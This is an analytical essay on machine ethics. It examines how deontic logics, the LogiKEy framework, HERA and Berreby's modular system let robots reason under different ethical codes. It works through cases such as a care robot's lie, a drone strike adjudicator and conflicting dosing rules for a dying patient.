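- **Agent neutrality.** Everyone must use the same ranking. Suppose R1 can either tell one lie or stay honest, in which case R2 will tell five. A strict ban on lying requires R1 to stay honest, so the outcome with R2's five lies must rank higher. If R2 had to choose between the same two outcomes, the ban would require it to avoid telling the five lies, so R1's single lie would have to rank higher. No single ranking can do both.
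- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one available option must be right. A theory on which the robot does wrong whichever twin it treats violates this condition, because a ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top.
- **Dominance.** Roughly, verdicts must stay consistent when the set of options changes. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a rule of manners that violates this kind of consistency: never take the largest slice of cake. If there is a small slice and a medium one, you must take the small one. If someone adds a large slice, you may take the medium one. The small slice must therefore rank above the medium one in the first case, but not in the second.

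A defender of consequentializing can reply to the examples about lies and cake in two ways. One is to give each robot its own ranking, as Dreier would allow. The other is to count "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when a larger one is left" as different outcomes. But if we can redescribe outcomes without limit, the ranking just records verdicts that we reached in some other way, much as code J recorded the verdict that H1 should die. Neither reply helps with dilemmas, since each robot's ranking would still put some option at the top. A logic built on rankings can therefore reproduce the verdicts of many theories that reject consequentialism, but not those of a theory with real dilemmas.

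### Making the logic replaceable

The strongest reply to these objections is to let the overseers swap the logic too. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a framework for this called LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology". Their earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, notes that there is no consensus on which deontic logic is best and that the answer may depend on the application.

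LogiKEy separates the parts of a system into layers:

| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the host logic | classical higher-order logic |
| L1 | a deontic logic, or a combination of logics | SDL |
| L2 | an ethical or legal theory | rules about personal data |
| L3 | an application | software that checks a smart home's actions |

If an application at L3 gives absurd results, its designers can revise the theory at L2 or replace the deontic logic at L1. They keep the same proof tools in either case, because those tools work on the host logic.

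Higher-order logic allows "all" and "some" to range over properties and functions as well as objects. LogiKEy uses this to define other logics within higher-order logic. It treats a moral formula as a property that a possible world has if the formula is true there. ○P is true at a world if P is true at every world that counts as acceptable from there. To get SDL, the designers add the condition that every world has at least one acceptable world, from which A3 follows.

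*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes how students can change the conditions for which worlds count as acceptable from a given world, and see the same software produce a different logic. For example, if every world counts as acceptable from itself, ○P implies P. If ○ means "ought", this would mean that nobody ever fails in a duty.

A designer could therefore add or remove a substantial moral assumption by editing one line. But as the twins example showed, removing the line behind A3 is not enough to allow for dilemmas. If a world has no acceptable worlds, "P is true at every acceptable world" holds for every P, so everything is obligatory there. The designer has to choose a different kind of logic. Benzmüller and colleagues mention systems that accommodate conflicts, in which ○p and ○¬p are consistent with each other but ○p and ¬○p are not.

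### Who should kill Mary?

Benzmüller and colleagues tested the framework on a version of Chisholm's puzzle they found in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data they have processed unlawfully. A separate agreement requires a company to keep a customer's data if it has processed them lawfully. The company has unlawfully processed the data of a customer, Peter.

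They first wrote these statements in SDL, using Isabelle/HOL, Isabelle's version for higher-order logic. Its automated tools derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The tools also proved that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought to keep them, and that someone ought to kill Mary, the other person named in the file.

The team then replaced SDL with system E, a logic due to the philosopher Lennart Åqvist. E ranks possible worlds from better to worse and has an operator for conditional obligation. ○(B/A), or "given A, B is obligatory", is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. We can see how this helps by ranking four worlds from Jones's story:

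| Does Jones operate? | Does he tell the patient he will? | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | best |
| yes | no | second |
| no | no | third |
| no | yes | worst |

Jones operates in the best world overall, so he ought to operate. He tells the patient in the best world where he operates, but not in the best world where he doesn't operate. All the duties in the story are therefore true together, and Jones's failure only means that the actual world is in one of the last two rows.

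With the GDPR rules in E, the software found a model in which every statement was true, so the contradiction was gone. It also found a counterexample to the claim that someone ought to kill Mary.

The published queries in E don't cover whether the company ought to erase Peter's data, but we can work out the answer. Peter's data are protected in every world of the formalization. In the best worlds, the company processes them lawfully and therefore keeps them, so the unconditional obligation is to keep the data. The obligation to erase them holds only given that the processing was unlawful. A robot that acted on the unconditional obligation would wrongly keep the data, so its designers also need a rule for choosing which facts go into the condition.

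Singh used a logic by Carmo and Jones for Kant's test. It has separate operators for what ought ideally to happen and what ought to happen once someone has done wrong. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this logic gives the intended duty to erase the data.

E solves the puzzle by ranking worlds, which could bring back the objection to Horty's logic. Designers who dislike rankings can use input/output logic, the preferred option in the earlier paper. It starts from an explicit list of norms of the form "if *a*, then *b*" and determines which of them apply to the facts, rather than defining duties by ideal or better worlds. In the GDPR example, the software proved that the company should erase the data and found counterexamples to two unwanted conclusions.

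### What the reply achieves

LogiKEy answers the objection that one fixed logic must favour some codes, but it weakens the claim of neutrality. Overseers were originally meant to change the code and keep the proof machinery. Now they may also have to change the rules of proof, and only the host logic and its tools stay the same. The choice of logic at L1 also has moral content. An engineer may make it by importing a file, but it involves deciding whether dilemmas exist, which is a question for a moral philosopher.

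Changing the logic also takes work. The designers of each new logic must prove that its translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid in the host. Benzmüller and colleagues have such a proof for E. Even a suitable logic can work badly with the available tools. A student project embedded a temporal relative of Horty's logic, but the software that searches for models and counterexamples did not respond in similar tests. The logic requires infinite models, and the software looked only for finite ones. Overseers might then get proofs but have no reliable way to confirm that a conclusion does not follow.

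Researchers have since extended the approach to more logics and larger texts. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) reports using SDL to represent parts of the Act, particularly its article on prohibited AI systems, and a conditional deontic logic for some duties that arise after a violation. The project also embedded a temporal deontic logic of agency, which can represent what agents do and what they ought to do.

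In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested how much the choice of logic matters when a language model writes the formulas. They collected 103 pieces of reasoning, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, lifesaving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. The language model translated the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into a chosen logic, and Isabelle/HOL tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation, up to three times.

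GPT-4o with SDL, which the paper calls KD, did best, producing a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67 percent). First-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, did best on commonsense reasoning but poorly overall. So the choice of logic affects which moral arguments the software accepts. But the test doesn't show that SDL is the best account of obligation. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that it is morally right. Some of the differences also come from translation. The more complex deontic logics led to more syntax errors, and SDL may have done better because it is easier to write.

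### Does the host logic take sides?

If every deontic logic is replaceable, any remaining bias must come from the host logic, classical higher-order logic. It has no symbol for obligation, so it has no axiom about dilemmas or remedies. It does assume that every statement is either true or false, but a moral theory embedded in it doesn't have to. Researchers have embedded many-valued logics, which have truth values besides true and false, so a theory can still treat some acts as neither right nor wrong. In the host logic, the statement "this moral claim has the third value" must still be either true or false.

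Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, warn that foundations can introduce "invisible assumptions". They chose classical higher-order logic for practical reasons, such as its mature tools, and say that designers could replace it too. One assumption they list is extensionality. In the standard LogiKEy embedding, two formulas that are true in exactly the same worlds count as the same, so an obligation can't apply to one and not the other.

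The usual "shallow" embedding can't distinguish between formulas that are true in exactly the same worlds. This is acceptable for most codes, but it may not be for a divine-command theorist who thinks that we ought to do what is right *under the description* "what God commands". If "Ana does what God commands" and "Ana does what is right" are true in exactly the same worlds, the embedding can't represent a duty to do the first that isn't also a duty to do the second. Designers can avoid this with a "deep" embedding, which represents each formula as a piece of syntax, so that equivalent formulas remain distinct. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) studies both kinds. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the software can now largely automate the proofs that the two kinds agree, at least for propositional and first-order modal logic.

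Conventions in the mathematical libraries built on a host logic may be a greater risk, because few overseers would think to check them. Benzmüller and colleagues discuss the convention that any number divided by zero is zero. This convention simplifies many proofs, and they don't want to abolish it, but they worry that later users will mistake such choices for neutral mathematics.

The convention could affect what a moral code requires. Suppose a ward's code requires its robot to maximise the patients' average well-being, which is their total well-being divided by their number. There are two patients, with well-being of -3 and -1, so the average is -2. If both die, the total and the number of patients are both 0, and the convention makes the average 0. Since 0 is greater than -2, the prover could derive that the robot ought to let them die. The overseers can block this proof by defining the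 average only for wards that have patients. They would then need another axiom to determine whether an empty ward is better or worse than one with unhappy patients.

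## What happens when the same case is judged under several codes?

Several groups outside Rensselaer have built software that applies many ethical principles separately to the same case. Their results show that changing the ethical code may also require adding facts to the model of the case, because the software can reach a verdict under a principle only if the model contains the facts that principle needs.

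### Eight principles and three treatments

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, split moral reasoning into four modules:

1. The **action model** works out what happens over time if the agent acts. It uses a version of the event calculus, which DCEC also builds on.
2. The **causal model** traces which later events the action brings about.
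3. The **model of the good** gives each event a weight, positive or negative.
4. The **model of the right** uses the other modules' results to classify each action as permissible or impermissible.

Programmers can replace one module and keep the other three. Berreby and colleagues intend the first two modules to contain no ethics. They complain that earlier systems, including Bringsjord and Taylor's divine-command work, often embed moral information in the program, so the software does little moral reasoning. Code J in the hospital example had this fault.

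Their test case is a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. The first version of the case treats helpfulness as the only value. Curing a patient is helpful (+1), killing one is the opposite (-1), and having no effect is neither. For groups of 100 patients, the totals are:

| Treatment | Recover | Die | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | -5 |
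| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Gamma has a complication. Thirty of its 50 recoveries depend on organ transplants from the 30 patients who die.

The software then applied eight principles:

| Principle | An action is forbidden if ... | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | permitted | permitted | permitted |
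| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another option's worst | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Benefits against costs | its total is negative | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | another option has a higher total | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule whose instances have a negative total | permitted | permitted | permitted |
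| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it causes an event that involves people and is not its aim | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, its total is negative, or a bad effect leads to a good one | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

We can trace each disagreement to a clause. Double effect and the comparison of benefits with costs differ only over Gamma, because only double effect has a clause about using a bad effect to produce a good one. Act utilitarianism rejects Beta because Gamma has a higher total, whereas the comparison of benefits with costs is made for each treatment separately. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, because the doctor classes all three treatments under one rule, "uncertain cures", whose instances total 20. If Alpha had its own rule, the total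 would be -5 and rule utilitarianism would forbid it.

The Kantian verdicts come from a clause that is much stricter than Kant's formula. Kant prohibited using people *merely as a means*. The patients who die under Alpha are not a means to anything, but the clause forbids any treatment that affects people in a way the doctor did not aim at. It even treats leaving patients unchanged as an effect, because the model represents this as an event that "involves" them. A treatment that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth would therefore be forbidden. A clause limited to harms that serve as means would forbid only Gamma. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their clauses are one of many possible translations.

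### The facts each principle needs

Berreby and colleagues replaced the value of helpfulness with a right to life to show how swapping a module changes the verdicts. Under their theory of rights, any event that involves people and doesn't violate the right counts as good, so patients whom the treatment leaves unchanged now add to the total. Alpha scores 15 + 65 - 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha, although its rule is unchanged. Alpha also becomes permissible under double effect and under the comparison of benefits with costs.

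The case doesn't include the option of treating nobody. If we add that option and model it as leaving all 100 patients unchanged, it scores 0 under the value of helpfulness but 100 under the right to life. An act utilitarian who accepted this theory of rights would then have to withhold all three treatments.

The action and causal models stay the same in both versions, which is a success for the modular design. But Berreby and colleagues knew in advance which eight principles they would apply, and they supplied the facts for all of them. The code of conduct and the Kantian rule never use the model of the good, so overseers who began with either would have had no reason to write down values or weights. They would have to add both before switching to act utilitarianism. Overseers switching from act utilitarianism to the Kantian rule would have to state the aim of each action, which only that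 rule uses. For rule utilitarianism, someone would have to assign each action to a rule.

The supposedly ethics-free modules also contain a moral judgement. The programmer named the event in which patients die "kill", and the code of conduct forbids all three treatments because of that word. Many people would deny that a doctor kills a patient who accepts a risky treatment and dies from it. If the event had been named "die", the prohibition would not have applied to any of the treatments.

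### One causal model, three principles

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. It represents a case as a "causal agency model", which lists the possible actions and their consequences, an equation for what causes each consequence, the utility of each action and consequence, and what the agent intends. A program then checks whether an action in the model satisfies the formulas that define a principle.

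In one case, a care robot wants the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The equations form a chain:

- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of -1, being healthy +5 and being unhealthy -5. The robot intends only that Mr. Smith be healthy.

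The other two cases are a trolley that a bystander can divert from five people to one, and an overloaded boat. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he dies and the other three live, but if they don't, the boat sinks and all four die. Lindner and colleagues report these verdicts:

| Principle | Divert trolley | Refrain | Throw man overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
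| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |

The utilitarian principle compares totals. Lying scores -1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores -5, so the robot should lie. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lying improves Mr. Smith's health but gives him a false belief, so the principle forbids neither option. In the boat, the man dies either way, so throwing him overboard is better in one respect and worse in none.

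Double effect forbids the lie because a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one, and Mr. Smith would not become healthy without the false belief. Applying this rule requires tracing the causal chain, which the utilitarian principle uses only to find out what happens in the end. Double effect also requires the agent to intend some good consequence, so the model has to include intentions, which neither of the other principles uses.

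Refraining is hard to judge under double effect because it has no direct consequences in these models. The table lists double effect as not applicable to refraining, while the paper's text describes refraining as permissible in the trolley and lying cases. Taken literally, the clauses would forbid refraining, because an agent can intend only consequences that its action influences, so a robot that refrains cannot intend a good one. The care robot would then do wrong whether it lied or not.

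### When the model changes the verdict

Lindner and colleagues also suggest a deontological version of the lying case, which assigns the -1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, but now because the act itself is bad. They didn't apply the Pareto principle to this version. If we apply it as printed, the definition covers only consequences, and lying has a good consequence and no bad ones. Lying therefore beats refraining, and the Pareto principle *requires* the robot to lie, even though a deontologist would make this change to condemn lying.

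The wording of an equation can matter just as much. In the boat model, the other three survive because the man is off the boat, not because he is dead, so his death is not a means. Imagine a similar model of pushing someone in front of a trolley. The push can pass if the equation makes the trolley stop when a person is in its way, because his death is then a side effect. It fails if the equation makes the trolley stop when he dies, because his death is then a means. The Rensselaer group's test for means, which deletes every formula that mentions the victim, rejected the push. So two formalizations of double effect can disagree about a standard case, and HERA's answer depends on how someone describes the collision.

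Principles can also need different evidence. In a puzzle that HERA borrows from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, a robot doesn't know whether people value cakes, deaths, both or neither, and it can either bake a cake or kill three people. It starts out treating the four possibilities as equally likely. It then sees somebody praise a cake, and later sees somebody condemn a death. Its confidence that baking is permissible changes as follows:

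| Principle | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pareto | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Being told that cakes are good doesn't help the utilitarian robot, because killing might still be better. Under double effect, the robot needs to know only about the cake. A robot that had gathered just enough evidence for one code could therefore lack evidence it needs after switching to another.

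Some principles need a different kind of model. Lindner and colleagues list the lack of explicit agents in their models as a limitation. This matters for any principle about how an action treats the people it affects. The University of Edinburgh's course page *Machine Ethics Part II* lists separate HERA tutorials for "utility based" and "Kantian" causal agency models.

### Judging others by their own ethics

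A robot that works alongside other machines may also have to judge actions that follow a code it doesn't share. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed agents for this purpose. Each agent has beliefs, desires, a theory of the good (moral values and rules) and a theory of the right (ethical principles and an order of preference among them). To judge another agent, it can use only its own information, or replace some or all of it with the other agent's.

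In a demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person around. When Little John gives money to Peter, Robin Hood classifies the gift as unethical, because his principles would have had him give to Paul. He then keeps his own values and principles but borrows Little John's beliefs, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and classifies the same gift as ethical. Someone who saw only the two verdicts might conclude that the agents had different ethical codes, when they disagreed about who was poor.

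### From several verdicts to one action

Dyoub and colleagues object that Berreby's framework judges an action by one principle at a time and gives the agent no final decision when principles conflict. This is accurate, but Berreby and colleagues say that they are concerned with assessing actions, not with what the agent does afterwards. Separate verdicts are useful for comparing theories, but a robot on a ward with eight principles still has to choose one action.

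Lindner and colleagues treat disagreement between principles as useful information. When principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask people what they think is right. This fits the Rensselaer method, in which the robot stops and consults its overseers if it reaches no verdict. When several principles permit a plan, more people may accept it. But whether principles agree depends on which ones somebody has installed. All three principles that Lindner and colleagues applied to the boat case permit throwing the man overboard, while no treatment in the medical case satisfies all eight of Berreby's.

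Cointe and colleagues had already made the single-principle criticism of earlier work that translated ethical principles into logic programs. Their answer is the order of preference. One of their examples is the case of the murderer at the door, who here also threatens to kill the agent if it won't cooperate. The agent has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie", and wants to avoid trouble. It evaluates three actions:

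| Action | Do what some moral rule or desire supports | Avoid what any moral rule forbids | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Lie | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Refuse to answer | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The agent ranks double effect above the other two principles, but double effect alone leaves a tie between telling the truth and refusing. The agent's second-ranked principle favours refusing, because telling the truth would help a murderer.

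This example doesn't test the order very well, because refusing satisfies every principle and would be chosen under any order. The order matters more for Robin Hood, who has no available action that is both moral and desirable. Only giving to Paul satisfies the next principle in his order. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian satisfy the one after that. If we swapped these two principles, those three actions would be approved instead of giving to Paul.

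Ranking the codes gives the agent a decision, but someone has to justify the ranking. Once the ranking is fixed, the agent is in effect running one larger code, and the overseers can disagree about the ranking just as they disagreed about the principles. Weighting each code by how likely it is to be correct would replace the ranking with a set of numbers, but someone would have to justify those too.

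More recent work plans sequences of actions rather than judging single ones. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that does this under several, possibly conflicting, moral theories when the results of actions are uncertain. It uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which roughly means imagining how a choice might turn out and asking whether it would still seem defensible. They tested the algorithm on a case about whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. They also state that each theory requires a different representation of the situation: utilitarianism measures numerical values, deontology analyses duties and virtue ethics emphasises character.

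### Which theories have researchers implemented?

The most detailed count comes from Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, who classified 49 papers by type of theory:

| Type of theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Particularist | 2 |
| Hybrid (more than one type) | 12 |
| Configurable (the user chooses) | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

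The entries add up to 50 because one paper describes two systems. No entry uses virtue ethics alone, and the list doesn't include the Rensselaer group's simulated market. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that general rules are easier to encode than judgements about particular cases, and that virtue ethics is too high-level to apply easily. So the spread may reflect what is convenient to program more than which theories researchers believe.

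The survey's "configurable" category best matches the claim of code-neutrality, and it includes the agents of Cointe and colleagues but nothing from Rensselaer. The survey classes Bringsjord and Taylor's divine-command work as deontological, the 2017 paper on double effect as a hybrid, and the group's 2005 paper on mechanised deontic logic as ambiguous. This is weak evidence against the group's claim, since the survey classifies papers one at a time and a paper about a single theory can still use a general method. The categories are also debatable, since HERA and Berreby's framework both count as hybrids although each was built to apply its principles separately.

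More implementations would not tell us which code to use. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no consensus on which theory suits which domain, and noted that researchers often validate their systems with dilemmas. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the papers offered only an informal evaluation or none. If a dilemma has no agreed answer, a table of verdicts can show that two codes give different verdicts, but not which one is mistaken.

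Codes also differ in how much computing they require. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar as an example. With 30 ingredients, deciding whether you like each one on its own takes 30 checks, but finding the best *combination* means comparing 2³⁰ - 1 = 1,073,741,823 salads. A robot with 30 optional tasks faces a similar increase if its overseers replace prohibitions on single acts with a duty to choose the best set of acts. Rules can also be hard to compute, however. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics become intractable, especially if the machine has to solve them perfectly.

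Similar differences appear in systems that learn. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) matches utilitarianism with reward functions, which score results during training, and deontology with absolute constraints. It matches virtue ethics with "policy priors", which steer learning towards stable, beneficial traits. Each switch between theories could therefore mean changing a different part of the system.

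A design called GRACE keeps moral reasoning in its own module. According to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), the moral module works out which general types of action are permitted, and a second module finds the most effective way to act within those limits. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning and large language models. Keeping moral reasoning separate should make it easier to replace one set of moral reasons with another, if the system already describes actions in the terms the new reasons use. If a delivery robot's software represents an action only as "deliver the parcel", it can't apply a ban on Saturday work until somebody adds the day of the week.

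## What does code-neutrality buy, and what does the proof guarantee?

Swapping ethical codes takes more than replacing one file, and the underlying logic suits some codes better than others. The method could still be worthwhile, because its main benefits require only that many of the codes institutions want can run on largely the same software.

### The case for neutrality

Because a neutral prover works with any ethical code, engineers can build one without deciding whether Kant was right about lying. An institution can leave such questions to ethicists, who can write the ethical code without learning how the prover searches for proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues think ethicists are well prepared for this work because they already state their theories in declarative sentences and reason about them with logic.

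A shared prover also saves effort. Suppose five hospitals want robots, and each has its own ethical code. If programmers built each code into the robots' software throughout, five teams would have to check five whole systems. With a shared prover, one team checks the prover, and each hospital checks only its own code and facts. Fixing a bug in the prover fixes it for all five hospitals. In 2006 the group predicted that libraries of common patterns of ethical reasoning would become as routine as other software libraries. It has since released its prover, ShadowProver, under an open-source licence.

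The hospitals don't have to trust the prover completely, because a small program can check that each line of a finished proof follows by an accepted rule. This check is easy, even though finding a proof can be hard.

Overseers can also test a code before any robot uses it. Suppose a committee runs two draft codes on the records of 300 past cases and finds that they disagree about 11. It can then focus on those 11 and trace each disagreement to particular formulas. An experienced nurse's unwritten sense of what is right may be wiser than either draft, but the committee can't test it on hundreds of cases this quickly.

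Finally, people who disagree about morality can share the tool. A Catholic hospital and a secular one might reject each other's rules on end-of-life care, but both want software that correctly derives what follows from either set. Bringsjord and colleagues quote Leibniz's hope that two disputing philosophers would one day sit down at their abacuses and say "Let us calculate". Calculation could show whether the hospitals disagree about a principle or about a fact, such as whether a certain drug shortens life, though it would not end their dispute. An institution that wants no ethical theory could load only the law, which Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) explicitly allow in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*.

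### What a proof establishes

Any proof that an action *a* is permissible uses a finite number of premises, P₁ to Pₙ, so it also establishes a single conditional:

(P₁ ∧ ... ∧ Pₙ) → "action *a* is permissible"

The logic guarantees this conditional, but it doesn't guarantee the premises.

Suppose a ward robot proves that it may give Omar penicillin. Its premises are a rule that it may give any prescribed drug to a patient who isn't allergic to it, a prescription, and a record that Omar has no allergies. The proof is valid even if the record or the rule is wrong. If the record is wrong, the drug could kill him. If the rule should also have required Omar's consent, the robot might treat him against his will. The programmer may also have mistranslated the rule, writing "no allergy on record" where the overseers had agreed on "not allergic", so that every patient with a blank record meets the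 condition.

Bringsjord and colleagues began their 2006 paper by asking how we can ensure that robots always behave ethically, and how we can know in advance that the codes their overseers chose will constrain them. Proofs address the second question directly, but they answer the first only if the overseers chose a correct code.

The paper also contrasts two ways of establishing that software deserves trust: testing it on many cases and proving that it will behave as expected. Bringsjord and colleagues are right that software can pass every test and fail the next time. A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. But a robot's facts about its ward come from cameras, sensors and records, which people trust because they have mostly worked so far, so the robot still depends on past trials for its premises. A unified architecture that combines sophisticated ethical theories with adaptive learning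 also remains an open challenge, according to *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025).

The Rensselaer group acknowledges that its verdicts depend on an assumed ethical theory. In a paper on mass shootings, the group proposes AI that guards guns. In one simulation, the software locks an attacker's rifle. In another, it leaves police guns working because the doctrine of double effect permits officers to shoot him. ShadowProver took less than a second for the first simulation and three seconds for the second. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the attack as impermissible "given, of course, a background ethical theory that is presumed".

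On that theory, killing is wrong because it cuts a person off from all their future goals. However, the paper summarises the main premise more broadly, as a ban on preventing other humans from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides it. Taken literally, this would forbid you to take the last parking space when you know another driver is heading for it, unless double effect excused you. The prover would derive that prohibition as correctly as the one on murder.

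### The drone strike

A military example from the group's 2021 paper on conflicting reports shows how much a verdict can depend on the premises. A NATO squad learns that terrorists may be using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. The squad is considering destroying the building, but civilians may be inside. Several machines inspect the building and report to an "adjudicator", a program that decides whether the strike satisfies the doctrine of double effect.

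Bringsjord and colleagues focus on the clause that requires the strike's net utility to exceed a positive threshold, γ. They assign these utilities themselves:

| What is inside the building | Utility of the strike |
|---|---|
| attackers and no civilians | γ |
| no attackers | 0 |
| any civilians, with or without attackers | -γ |

(Strictly, even the first row fails, because γ does not exceed γ, but the example treats it as passing.) The reports then arrive one at a time:

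| Source | Report | Does the clause hold? |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | nobody is inside | no |
| Low-altitude drone with a bug | someone is both inside and not inside | no opinion |
| Wall-penetrating radar | two people are inside, apparently assembling a weapon | yes |
| Low-altitude drone after repair | the two people are civilians with a car engine | no |

Other things being equal, the adjudicator finds a view more reasonable when more of the other agents hold it. After the repaired drone's report replaces the faulty one, two sources reject the clause and one accepts it, so the adjudicator concludes that the strike doesn't comply with double effect.

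This is the right result for the two men with the engine, but it was partly luck. The high-altitude drone's report counted against the strike because the drone mistakenly reported an empty building. Without that mistake, the reports would have been tied one to one.

The utilities matter just as much. Suppose the reports, the doctrine and the reasoning software stay the same, but the squad's overseers think that destroying an empty building is worth 2γ, because it denies the terrorists a base. The high-altitude drone's report now supports the strike, since 2γ exceeds γ. Two sources support the clause and one contradicts it, so the adjudicator concludes that it holds. If the other clauses hold too, the strike, which kills the two civilians, complies with double effect.

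The row about civilians also contains a strong moral view, close to an absolute ban on strikes that endanger civilians, even though the clause is supposed to weigh benefits against harms. If the building holds one caretaker and a group about to kill 400 people, the strike still scores -γ. Many people would support such a ban, but it is an assumption given to the software.

Bringsjord and colleagues set the other clauses aside with further assumptions. They write that "as a matter of empirical fact" blowing up a structure is generally not forbidden in itself. But whether it is wrong depends on the code, even if it may be an empirical fact that most codes allow it. They also concede that they implemented only part of the reasoning and assumed that the machines could perceive what they needed to.

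The abstract promises a recommendation that is "ethically correct (relative to underlying ethical principles)". The qualification in parentheses is accurate, but the verdict on the scenario omits it, concluding that the strike "cannot be ethically sanctioned". A commander who read only the verdict could easily miss that it depends on a table of utilities somebody else filled in.

### One injection, two theories

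If a hospital blends theories, with utilitarian rules for painkillers and deontological ones for mercy killing, a single injection can fall under both.

Suppose a robot looks after Elsa, who is dying and in severe pain. The overseers have scored the three available doses:

| Dose | Relief from pain | Loss from an earlier death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 7 | 0 | 7 |
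| High | 12 | -3 | 9 |

The utilitarian rule requires the dose with the highest total, and the deontological rule forbids hastening a patient's death. We can write h for "the robot gives Elsa the high dose", d for "the robot hastens Elsa's death" and q for any act at all. In standard deontic logic (SDL), the proof runs:

1. ○h (from the utilitarian rule and the table)
2. ○¬d (from the prohibition)
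3. ○(h → d) (even in an ideal world, the high dose hastens her death)
4. ○d (from 1 and 3, by A2)
5. ¬○¬d (from 4, by A3)
6. ○¬d ∨ ¬○¬q (from 2, because "P" implies "P or Q")
7. ¬○¬q (from 5 and 6)

Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other, and line 7 means that q is permissible. Since q can be anything, the robot has a proof that it may switch off the ventilators on another floor. The prover could also prove that switching them off is forbidden, by putting ○¬q in the second half of line 6, but a robot that needs only a proof of permissibility could still go ahead.

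The two rules are consistent until a patient like Elsa arrives. If the high dose gave 9 units of relief instead of 12, its total would be 6, the medium dose would have the highest total, and the rules would not contradict each other. Checking the code alone could therefore miss the problem. To find it early, the overseers could add imaginary patients to the facts and use a model finder to check whether all the formulas can be true together.

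The overseers could then repair the code by giving one rule priority. Asimov's laws work this way, since a robot must obey human orders except where they conflict with the first law. For Elsa, the overseers could have the robot choose the best dose among those that don't hasten death, or they could suspend the ban on hastening death whenever the best dose would break it.

Alternatively, they could limit the scope of the rules, so that the prohibition covers some acts and the utilitarian rule covers the rest. The prohibition might cover only injections meant to kill, or it might cover every injection that hastens death.

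Some of these repairs agree about Elsa but disagree about other cases. Suppose the robot could also give her an injection meant to end her life, with a total of 10:

| Repair | Choice among the three doses | Choice if the fatal injection is available |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibition has priority | medium | medium |
| The utilitarian rule has priority | high | fatal injection |
| The prohibition has a narrow scope | high | high |
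| The prohibition has a broad scope | medium | medium |

Each repair removes the contradiction, and the prover can confirm this. Choosing between the repairs means deciding whether Elsa's relief can justify shortening her life, and whether it matters that nobody intends her death. Utilitarians and deontologists already disagree on these questions, so assigning each theory its own domain only postpones them.

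Limiting the scope doesn't prevent every conflict either, because rules that cover different acts can still require the robot to be in two places at once. For example, the utilitarian rule might require it to stay and adjust Elsa's dose while a deontological rule requires it to go down the corridor and help a patient who has fallen.

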